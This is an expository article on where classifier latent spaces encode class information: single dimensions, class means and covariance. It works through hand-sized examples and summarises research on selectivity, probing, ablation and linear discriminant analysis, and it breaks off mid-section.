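# Where classifiers encode class membership: single latent dimensions, class means and covariance

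## Latent spaces, class labels and the statistics that separate classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. A neural-network classifier works in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives, and the last layer computes one score per class. An input's latent vector is the list that a chosen layer computes for it. Each entry in the list is a latent dimension, and the set of all possible lists is the latent space.

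If the network can tell cats from dogs, their latent vectors must differ systematically. The network could encode "cat" as a high value in a single dimension, such as dimension 212. It could also encode "cat" as a position in the latent space, which takes many dimensions to specify. Or it could use the way dimensions vary together. For example, two dimensions might rise and fall together for cats but move in opposite directions for dogs, even though neither dimension alone distinguishes the classes.

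Researchers have long debated whether a class is encoded in a single latent dimension or in its mean position across many. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of lecture notes, describes a "local" view, in which individual neurons stand for individual concepts, and the "distributed" view that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart put forward in the 1980s, in which all the neurons store the information jointly. Bau notes that some neurons do seem to match a single concept, but many don't. A difference in covariance between classes is harder to spot than either kind of encoding and is easy to mistake for a difference in means, so these terms need careful definitions.

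### From a latent vector to class probabilities

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) divides a classifier into two parts. The first part, everything up to the last hidden layer (also called the penultimate layer), maps an image to a latent vector. The second part is a single linear layer that gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the latent dimensions plus a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

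Here are four made-up latent vectors with only two dimensions, small enough to do everything by hand.

| Image | Class | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0 | 0 |
| B | cat | 2 | 2 |
| C | dog | 4 | 6 |
| D | dog | 6 | 4 |

Suppose the final layer's dog score is half the sum of the two dimensions, minus 3, and its cat score is the negative of that. Image B then scores 1 for cat and −1 for dog, so softmax gives cat a probability of e / (e + 1/e), or 88%. Images C and D both score 2 for dog and −2 for cat, so each gets a 98% probability of dog.

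Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the softmax total. The logarithm of that ratio is a weighted sum of latent dimensions, and the weights are the difference between the two classes' weights in the final layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models, where the "classes" are possible next words. In the example, the log-odds of dog over cat are dimension 1 plus dimension 2, minus 6. The weights define a direction in the latent space, and a single dimension is the special case where only one weight is non-zero.

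A classifier's final layer doesn't need a separate dimension for each class. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) reports that Inception v3, an image classifier, still reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when its latent vector was reduced to two dimensions. The latent vectors formed a star with a separate arm for each class, so the network encoded classes as directions. This shows that a network can encode classes this way, but not that networks normally do, because an ordinary penultimate layer has hundreds of dimensions and isn't forced to.

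### Means, covariances and how they add up

The marginal of a latent dimension is its distribution, ignoring all other dimensions. Among the cats in the table, dimension 1 takes the values 0 and 2. A class mean is the average latent vector of a class, which is (1, 1) for the cats and (5, 5) for the dogs.

Variance is the average squared deviation of one dimension from its mean. Covariance is the average, over examples, of the product of two dimensions' deviations from their means. Relative to their own mean, the cats are at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so both products are +1 and the covariance is +1. The dogs are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) relative to theirs, so their covariance is −1. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 whatever the units.

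A covariance matrix collects these numbers in a grid. The diagonal entries are variances, which describe the spread along each axis, and the off-diagonal entries describe how the cloud of points tilts. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) explains this for network activations. A per-class covariance is the matrix for one class, computed around that class's own mean. Higher-order statistics describe whatever the mean and covariance leave undetermined. The most familiar is skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution.

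Now pool the cats and dogs and compute the covariance around the overall mean, (3, 3). The total covariance is exactly the average of the within-class covariances (weighted by class size, if the classes are unequal) plus the covariance of the class means around the overall mean:

total covariance = average within-class covariance + between-class covariance

The proof splits each example's deviation from the overall mean into its class mean's deviation from the overall mean and its own deviation from its class mean. Multiplying out the deviations also produces cross terms, but they vanish because the within-class deviations average to zero in each class. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) applies the same split to a whole matrix of latent vectors, separating the centred class means, repeated for every example, from the within-class deviations.

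| | Variance, dimension 1 | Variance, dimension 2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average within-class | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between-class | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.8 in the pooled data. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the class means, because dogs have a higher mean than cats on both dimensions.

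If four cats at (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) replace the original two, and four dogs at (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) and (6, 6) replace the original two, neither class has any correlation. The total variances are still 5 and 5, the total covariance is still 4, and the average within-class covariance is also unchanged. These two summaries therefore can't distinguish a dataset whose classes have opposite correlations from one whose classes have none. Detecting a difference in covariance between classes requires computing each class's covariance separately.

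Papyan and colleagues found that within-class variation shrinks towards zero when a network is trained long after it reaches perfect training accuracy, part of a pattern they named neural collapse. In the limit, every image of a cat would have the same latent vector, and only the class means would matter. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, split the variation up by direction in a ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet. Within-class variation fell steadily along the directions that separate the class means but grew in the remaining directions, so plenty of covariance was left to measure in this network.

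### What happens if you forget to subtract the mean

Some methods average the products of the latent dimensions without first subtracting the mean. This gives an uncentred second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance matrix plus the outer product of the mean with itself (the matrix of all pairwise products of the mean's entries).

For the dogs, the raw products of dimension 1 and dimension 2 are 24 and 24, so the uncentred entry is 24. Subtracting the product of the means, 5 × 5 = 25, gives the actual covariance, −1. The uncentred entry is positive only because it includes the means, so it wrongly suggests that the two dimensions rise together in dogs, when one tends to fall as the other rises.

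This is an ordinary mistake, because uncentred matrices appear in well-regarded research. Feucht points one out in ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) deliberately uses one for the pooled data and splits it into the ordinary within-class covariance plus a between-class matrix built from the raw class means. Using such a matrix is fine as long as nobody calls a class difference in it a covariance difference without checking the means.

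### Where the class could be

These definitions let us expand "a slot, a position or a pattern" into a longer list of possible carriers. A classifier could encode the class in any one of them or in a combination.

| Carrier | Smallest kind of example |
|---|---|
| Location of a single dimension | Dimension 1 averages 0 for cats and 5 for dogs |
| Spread of a single dimension | Dimension 1 is −1 or 1 for cats, −3 or 3 for dogs |
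| Mean difference across many dimensions | Each of 100 dimensions averages slightly higher for dogs |
| Within-class correlation | Cats at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), dogs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Higher-order structure | Three dimensions, each −1 or 1, whose product is always 1 for cats and −1 for dogs |

A mean difference spread across many dimensions can separate two classes even when each dimension is almost useless alone. Suppose each of the 100 dimensions is normally distributed, independently of the others, and dogs average 0.2 standard deviations higher than cats on every one. The best threshold on any single dimension classifies 54% of cases correctly, barely better than a coin flip. Adding all 100 dimensions together increases the gap between the classes to 2 standard deviations, and the best threshold on the sum classifies 84% correctly. The class is therefore easy to read from a direction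 in the latent space, although no single dimension identifies it and the classes have the same covariance.

The correlation example is the original table after subtracting each class's mean. In both classes, every dimension is −1 half the time and 1 half the time, so the marginals, and therefore the means, are identical. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) builds a large version of this as a test for simulated neurons. It has 200 input channels in 20 blocks of ten, and before a final rescaling the correlation is 0.9 between channels in the same block and 0.3 between channels in different blocks. The four classes differ only in which channels share a block. The rescaling then gives every channel the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in every class, so no single channel carries information about the class. The task shows that correlation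 alone can carry a label, but because the class was encoded this way by design, it is not evidence of how often trained networks arrange their latent vectors like this.

For the higher-order example, suppose all the allowed combinations of −1 and 1 are equally common. In both classes, every mean is then 0, every variance is 1 and every pairwise covariance is 0. The classes differ only when three dimensions are considered together.

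Asking whether class membership is encoded in single dimensions or in covariance is badly posed, because the two categories overlap and don't cover every case. A difference in the spread of one dimension fits both, since the variance of that dimension is an entry in the covariance matrix. Neither category includes a mean difference across 100 dimensions. Classes can also differ in several ways at once, as the original cats and dogs do in their location along each dimension, their overall means and their within-class correlation. How a difference is categorized also depends on the choice of axes, since rotating the correlation example by 45 degrees turns it into a difference in spread.

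*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the neuron, the direction or the population as a hypothesis to test. Finding the class in one of these doesn't rule out the others, and the evidence collected in the paper is mixed. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons, but in some artificial networks, manipulating single interpretable units changed the output.

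### Present, readable and used

"The latent vector encodes the class" can mean three things. It can mean that some function of the vector, however complicated, would recover the class, or that a simple readout could. It can also mean that the network uses the class information in the vector to produce its answer, which is the only one of the three claims that is about how the network works.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses intercepted encrypted messages to show that data can contain information an observer can't read. By the standard measure from information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but to anyone without it they are noise. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of allowed predictors. This information is the uncertainty about the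 label when the best predictor in the family sees nothing, minus the uncertainty when the best predictor sees the data. Uncertainty is measured as the average negative log-probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label.

In the correlation example, cats and dogs are equally common, so the starting uncertainty is one bit. A linear readout with a softmax can do no better than answer 50:50 for every point, so its usable information is zero. A straight line can still put three of the four points on the correct side, which is why it helps to look at the probabilities as well as the accuracy. The product of the dimensions is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so a readout that can multiply dimensions together can use the full bit. A network's layers can help in the same way. They can't add information about the class that wasn't in the image, but they can compute the product, which a linear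 readout can then use.

Researchers test readability with a probe, a classifier they train on the activations. The result depends heavily on how they define the classes. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classes were "my stone" and "your stone" instead. Colour follows from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so if the activations encode the turn, they also encode the colour, but in a form that linear probes decode poorly.

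A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a successful probe can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible one may compute the property itself or fit noise. It recommends using simple probes and comparing them against random labels.

The penultimate layer can contain information that the network doesn't use, and algebra can largely show which information that is. Images C and D differ but get identical probabilities, because the final layer uses only the sum of the two dimensions. All the variation among the dogs runs along a direction that has no effect on the output. A quadratic readout could use the negative correlation in dogs, because it can include squares and products of the dimensions, but this final layer can't. In general, softmax probabilities depend only on differences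 between scores, so with ten classes and 768 latent dimensions, at most nine independent directions affect the probabilities, and variation along the other 759 or more does not.

Finding out which information a network uses in its earlier layers takes experiments. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the shapes in simple images, from one to ten. This type of network keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector for the whole. They trained linear probes to predict the count from these vectors, and transplanted vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects were over 90% accurate, but transplanting those patches did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches did much worse,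 yet transplants could flip the answer. The lack of effect in the final layers is unsurprising, since a standard vision transformer makes its prediction from the summary vector, and by the end no layers remain to carry information from the patches into it. But probes could also read the count from the summary vector with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while transplanting it changed the answer only in the last ones. The study used a single trained model and synthetic images, though the pattern held across 20 image pairs.

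*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split inside probes. It breaks activations into features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing the features in both groups changed the model's output far more than removing the same number of random features. Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

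## Class information in single latent dimensions

A dimension encodes the class in the strong sense if it identifies one class, for example if dimension 212 is high for cats and low for everything else. It encodes the class in the weak sense if its marginal distribution differs between classes. In the earlier example, dogs average 0.2 standard deviations higher than cats on each of 100 dimensions, so all 100 encode the class, but only in the weak sense.

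The weak claim follows almost automatically, because if two classes have different means, their averages must differ in at least one dimension. The strong claim is more interesting because, if it were true, you could identify the class from the value of a single dimension.

### Measuring one dimension at a time

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measure how strongly a unit prefers one class with a selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

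selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A unit whose average activation is 5 for dogs and 1 for every other class has a selectivity index of (5 − 1) / (5 + 1), or 0.67. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for only one class). *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses a different index, based on the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

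The area under the ROC curve (AUC) of a dimension is the probability that a random dog has a higher value on it than a random cat, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the dimension ranks neither class above the other overall, and 1 means every dog is above every cat. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the dimension's value gives about the label. It is zero exactly when the dimension's marginal distribution is the same in every class, so it tests the weak claim directly.

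These measures can give completely different results. In the three made-up units below, cats and dogs are equally common. Where a class has two values listed without percentages, the values are equally likely.

| Values for cats | Values for dogs | Selectivity index | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | Always 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Always 0 | 0 for 99% of dogs, 1 for the rest | 1 | 0.505 | 0.005 bits |
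| 4 or 6 | 2 or 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The unit that is always 9 for one class and 10 for the other separates the classes perfectly, but its selectivity index is tiny because the index compares the gap between averages with the overall level of activation. The unit that is active for 1% of dogs has a perfect index, although it is inactive for the other 99%. The last unit has the same average for both classes, so neither the index nor the AUC detects the difference in spread that distinguishes them.

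None of this shows whether the network uses the unit. To test that, researchers use ablation, fixing the unit's output at a constant, usually zero, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. But ablation can miss redundant units. If two units are copies of each other, removing either one may barely affect performance, even though the network depends on the information they share.

### Why single units might be special

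The argument that units are the natural parts of a network to interpret has two premises. The first is that networks apply nonlinear functions to each dimension separately, which makes the axes special. The second is that some units respond selectively to recognizable things.

The premise about nonlinear functions is correct but limited. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The effect of ReLU therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas in a purely linear network the next layer could compensate for any rotation.

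Training does not necessarily put one class, or one feature of any kind, on each axis. Bau's lecture notes describe experiments in which small networks had to represent many features in fewer hidden dimensions. Networks without a nonlinearity kept the most important features and dropped the rest, while networks with one stored more features than they had dimensions, along overlapping directions, when the features were rarely active. This is called superposition, and it is nearly the opposite of one feature per axis. Most of these networks applied ReLU to the output rather than the hidden layer, so they show that a nonlinearity makes superposition possible, not how ReLU affects the dimensions it acts on.

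The premise also applies less to the penultimate layer than to earlier ones. ReLU often produces that layer's values, but the next layer is linear, so it can use any direction as easily as an axis.

### Are units more meaningful than random directions?

Early evidence for selective units came from examining what a unit's most activating images have in common. As a control, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions (random weighted sums of units) in networks trained on ImageNet and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The top images for a single unit shared properties, such as a rounded lower stroke, but so did the top images for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in its individual units.

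The experiment relied on judgment by eye, without a score, so it couldn't show that units and random directions are equally meaningful. It did show that coherent top images are weak evidence that a direction is meaningful. If similar images have similar latent vectors, the images that score highest along almost any direction will look alike.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well individual units matched concepts, instead of judging by eye. They studied convolutional networks, where a unit is a filter applied at every position in the image to produce a map of activations. They collected images in which people had labelled the pixels showing each concept, such as a lamp, a wheel or a striped texture. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then divided the area where these places overlapped the concept by the total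 area covered by either. If the result was above 0.04, they called the unit a detector for that concept. This threshold is lenient, but they report that changing it didn't change how networks ranked.

They then rotated the latent space at random. In AlexNet, an image network, trained here to recognize scenes, this reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80% in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation, so a network doesn't need interpretable units to classify well. Ordinary training still produced far more of them than random directions would give. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, found a significant drop in both of the networks it rotated.

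I think this is good evidence that the axes are special in these layers, but it has two limits.

The comparison is with random directions, so a carefully chosen weighted sum of units could still match a concept better than any single unit does. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that researchers can often find directions that encode single features, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), for example, units in the last two hidden layers of an image classifier tended to respond to a mixture of concepts, and the image that best activated one of them combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

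The other limit is that a unit can detect a concept that several classes share. A unit that detects lamps in a scene classifier could help to recognize bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies, so it would be meaningful but a poor indicator of any one class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes scene classifiers as breaking down the recognition of each scene into visual concepts that matter for it. That supports interpreting single units, but not the strong claim that they encode classes.

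### Do networks rely on their selective units?

If a network represented its classes in single units, removing the most class-selective units should harm its performance the most. Morcos and colleagues tested this on a small fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and compared the increase in test loss with the unit's selectivity. In the convolutional networks, they treated each activation map as one unit.

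On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Selectivity rises with depth, and removing units from early layers did more damage, so pooling all the layers can by itself produce a negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and later layers showed no relationship. This still counts against the strong claim, because you would expect to find units for whole classes in the later layers. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity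 index gave similar results.

They also found that batch normalization, a common technique for rescaling activations during training, lowered the selectivity of units while raising their mutual information with the class. Each unit carried more information about class membership but was less specific to any one class.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews later ablation studies, which had mixed results. One study confirmed the earlier findings for single units, but selectivity appeared beneficial when it removed many units together, as you'd expect if selective units are redundant. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a selective unit reduced accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class the unit preferred. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, so overall accuracy could hide these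 losses.

Redundancy can't explain everything, however. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) removed units cumulatively from a fully trained ResNet-50 and found that removing the most selective units first was less damaging than removing units in random order.

### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation only shows what happens when you damage a network that learned to rely on all its units. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training objective:

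loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For each setting, 20 networks were trained with different random seeds. The output layer was left out because its units have to be class-selective.

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
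| Same, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Same, α = −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from ordinary training |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, selectivity cut by a factor of about 2.5 | Lower | No effect |
| Same, selectivity cut by a factor of about 20 | Near 0 | About 2% lower |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The drop was significant even at the smallest positive α tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

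One objection is that training with the penalty might have lowered the index without making the class harder to read from the networks. It could have moved the selectivity from the axes to other directions, where a weighted sum would read the class just as easily. It could also have raised every activation. A unit that outputs 0 for cats and 1 for dogs has an index of 1. Adding 9 to all its outputs gives the first unit in the table above, which has an index of 0.05 but carries the same information.

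Leavitt and Morcos compared networks trained with and without a penalty on class selectivity, using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations, rescalings and constant shifts. On Tiny ImageNet, for all but the weakest penalty, penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate or shift the activations. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity, and this maximum fell as the penalty grew.

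But the maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. So close to the output, the networks may have kept their class selectivity in directions other than the axes, so the experiment provides little evidence against class *directions* where they matter most. The strong claim still fails, since the networks classified well without putting classes on single units.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from this work that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. I would limit that conclusion to the image-classifying convolutional networks the experiments covered, and to selectivity for classes rather than for visual concepts. Single units can still affect what a network does, as the paper cites studies that used selective units to alter a network's behaviour.

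### Models trained to put classes on the axes

Even if ordinary training doesn't give each class its own dimension, you can train a model to organize its dimensions by class. Most of the examples here are autoencoders, not classifiers. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short latent vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a probability distribution for each latent dimension instead of a single value.

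Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, start from a sparse VAE, which switches each latent dimension on or off for each input. They use class labels in the training objective, adding a penalty whenever two images of the same class have different probabilities of switching a dimension on.

On MNIST, images of the same digit tended to share active dimensions. Dimensions 2 and 18 were active for every digit and controlled the thickness and rotation of the strokes. Dimension 6 was active for 4s and 9s and controlled where the horizontal and vertical strokes meet. Dimension 20 was active for 3s, 5s and 8s and controlled the size of the lower loop.

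None of these dimensions identifies a single digit. Knowing that dimension 6 is active narrows the choice to 4 or 9. Its value describes variation within those digits, so most of the class information is in whether the dimension is active. The sparse VAE without the extra penalty had much less consistent patterns. Its dimension 20 also controlled the lower loop of 3s and 5s, though, so some of the structure can appear without labels. The evidence for what each dimension means comes from changing its value and looking at the resulting images.

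Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck*, train a classifier that keeps the first few latent dimensions for each input and sets the rest to zero. The number kept varies between inputs, and on MNIST its distribution differs between digits. The number of active dimensions can therefore carry some class information.

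*Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed, 2026) presents ODIN, an autoencoder that orders its latent dimensions without using labels. ODIN reconstructs each input from the first dimension alone, then from the first two, and so on, and training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors. Because every reconstruction uses the first dimension, the information most useful for reconstruction tends to end up there. Training also penalizes overlap between dimensions.

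ODIN was trained with seven latent dimensions on MNIST images of 1s and 2s, then tested on how well the first dimension alone separated the two digits.

| Method | AUC of the first dimension |
|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.994 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.979 |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.964 |
| POLCA, another ordered autoencoder | 0.860 |
| VAE | 0.701 |

The AUC of 0.994 is weaker evidence for single dimensions than it appears, because the task is very easy. The difference between a 1 and a 2 is the largest source of variation in these images, so a method that puts the largest variation in its first dimension will also put the class there. PCA, a much older linear method, comes fairly close to the same score. The standard autoencoder's high score is surprising, because nothing makes its first dimension special. It suggests that many of the autoencoder's dimensions separated the two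 digits, which is consistent with the weak claim.

When the label isn't the largest source of variation in the data, ODIN doesn't encode it in the first latent dimension. Schreiber and colleagues also trained ODIN on 144,000 measurements of the light that a diamond sample emitted at different temperatures. In all ten training runs, the first dimension followed the overall brightness and the second followed the temperature. In standard autoencoders, the dimensions that carried temperature changed from run to run. A linear regression on all the latent dimensions predicted temperature about equally well from either model, so ODIN had changed where the temperature information was without changing how much there was.

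These results show that training can impose class structure, or an order that happens to match the classes, on single dimensions. They aren't evidence that ordinary classifiers are organized this way. If anything, the need for an extra penalty suggests that they often aren't.

### When most dimensions barely differ between classes

Vogelsanger and Federau (2021), in *Latent Space Analysis of VAE and Intro-VAE*, give an example without such a penalty. They trained autoencoders, without labels, on 5,404 brain scans from healthy people, people with multiple sclerosis (MS) and people with leukoencephalopathy, which is damage to the brain's white matter. Most latent dimensions had almost the same distribution in every group.

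They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions along which the class means are far apart compared with the spread within classes. With a model that had 256 latent dimensions, this method found 89% of the MS scans in the test set, and 92% of the scans it labelled as MS were MS scans. For comparison, labelling every scan as MS would have been right 56% of the time.

Most single dimensions hardly show the diagnosis, but that doesn't mean it must be in the covariance. Linear discriminant analysis succeeded without using covariance differences, because it uses differences between class means and assumes that every class has the same covariance. Its success could come from a few informative dimensions or from many weak ones that add up. Vogelsanger and Federau picked out two dimensions with different distributions across the groups. Changing dimension 175 altered the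 shape of a fluid-filled cavity in the brain, and changing dimension 76 altered the overall shading of the image.

The shading is a warning sign because the MS scans used different scanner settings from the others, including settings that control image contrast. The groups also differed in age, averaging 39 for healthy people, 46 for people with MS and 75 for people with leukoencephalopathy. The latent vectors clearly separate the MS scans from the rest, but the separation may reflect scanner settings or age as much as disease. Repeating the analysis on people of similar ages, all scanned with the same settings, would help distinguish these effects.

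## Class information in means and directions

Linear discriminant analysis found most of the MS scans even though most latent dimensions barely differed between the groups. This can happen, for example, when small differences in the class means add up across many dimensions.

### Adding up weak dimensions

In the earlier example, dogs average 0.2 higher than cats on each of 100 independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold on a single dimension is 0.1 from each average, so it is only 54% accurate.

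When all 100 dimensions are added, the gap between the class averages grows to 100 × 0.2 = 20. The variances of independent dimensions also add up, so the sum has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The gap is therefore 2 standard deviations, the threshold is 1 standard deviation from each average, and accuracy is 84%. The gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so accuracy would reach 98% with 400 dimensions.

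The cat and dog classes differ only in their means. If you subtract each class's mean from its latent vectors, the two classes have the same distribution, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

But covariance affects how well the sum of the small differences separates the classes. Suppose every pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.3 in both cats and dogs. The variance of the sum would rise from 100 to 3,070, because each of the 9,900 off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix would contribute 0.3. The gap of 20 would then be only 0.36 standard deviations, and accuracy would fall to 57%, even though the class means hadn't changed.

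### The best linear rule for Gaussian classes

A plain sum works in this example because every dimension is equally informative and has the same relationship to the others. In general, the best weights depend on the covariance. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, with different means but the same covariance matrix, Σ. The log of a class's probability density at a latent vector x is then:

log density = constant − ½ (x − class mean)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − class mean)

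The product after the ½ is the squared distance from x to the class mean, in units that account for the spread and correlation of the dimensions (the squared Mahalanobis distance). To get the log-odds of dog over cat, subtract the cats' log density from the dogs'. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x for each class, and these cancel because Σ is the same. Everything left is either constant or a weighted sum of the latent dimensions, with these weights:

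weights = Σ⁻¹ (dog mean − cat mean)

This is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher arrived at in 1936 by looking for the directions with the most variation between classes relative to that within them. Bolatov, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2026), in *Simplex Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, confirm on synthetic data that both approaches give the same decision boundaries when the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance. If each class had its own covariance, the terms with products of dimensions wouldn't cancel, and the best rule would be quadratic.

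When the classes are equally common, the rule's accuracy depends only on the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. This accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below half that distance.

### A dimension that helps without differing between classes

The inverse covariance in this formula can give a large weight to a dimension that has the same distribution in both classes. Suppose two dimensions each have a variance of 1 in both classes, and the correlation between them is 0.8 in both. Dogs average 1 higher than cats on dimension 1, and the two classes have the same average on dimension 2.

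Dimension 1 alone gives an accuracy of 69%. Dimension 2 on its own has exactly zero mutual information with the class. But the formula gives weights of 2.78 for dimension 1 and −2.22 for dimension 2, and using both raises accuracy to 80%.

Dimension 2 helps because it measures some of the noise in dimension 1. When both are high, the most likely reason is shared variation unrelated to the class. Subtracting 0.8 times dimension 2 from dimension 1 removes this shared variation. The variance falls from 1 to 0.36, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. The gap between the classes is still 1, which is now 1.67 standard deviations.

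All the class information is in the mean of dimension 1, not in the covariance. Removing dimension 2 reduces accuracy because the two dimensions are correlated, but the correlation is 0.8 for both cats and dogs, so it doesn't distinguish the classes. For the same reason, a large weight in a probe or a final layer doesn't show that a dimension differs between classes.

Shared correlation can also reduce accuracy. If dogs averaged 1 higher on both dimensions, the best rule would be 76% accurate with independent dimensions but only 70% accurate with a correlation of 0.8, because the second dimension would mostly repeat the first.

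### Linear readouts need different class means

Linear discriminant analysis assumes Gaussian classes, but real latent vectors often aren't Gaussian. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from latent vectors, proves without this assumption that if every class has the same mean, no linear readout can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the latent vector.

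The proof requires the latent vectors to have a finite mean, every class to have a non-zero probability, and the loss to be convex in the readout's scores. A loss is convex if its value at an average of several scores is never higher than the average of its values at those scores. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers (the average negative log-probability of the correct class), is convex.

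The loss is convex, so the average loss over all dogs is at least the loss at their average score. That average is the score of the mean dog vector, because the readout is linear. The same holds for cats. If the mean dog and mean cat vectors are equal, they get the same score, and the readout does no better than predicting that score for every input.

*LEACE* also proves the converse for cross-entropy. If no linear readout can beat the best constant prediction, the class means must be equal. The best constant prediction gives each class its actual frequency. At that prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to one class's weights is that class's frequency times the difference between the overall mean and the class mean. If the two means differ, some small change in the weights lowers the loss. The proof extends to other losses with bounded slopes, provided that the slope for an incorrect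 class's score is never zero and doesn't depend on which other class is correct.

Another equivalent condition is that every latent dimension has zero covariance with every class label, coded as 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else. This covariance equals the class's frequency times the difference between the dimension's class mean and its overall mean, so it measures a difference in means, not how latent dimensions vary together.

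This result applies to almost every working classifier. With ten equally common classes, giving each a probability of 10% yields a cross-entropy of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10). If a network with a linear final layer has a cross-entropy below 2.30 on a balanced set of images, the class means in its penultimate layer must differ on those images. The result doesn't determine how large the differences are or rule out that the covariances differ too. It also doesn't extend to earlier layers, since nonlinear layers can create mean differences that weren't there before.

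### Accuracy above chance with equal means

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose a single latent dimension takes these values, with the two classes equally common:

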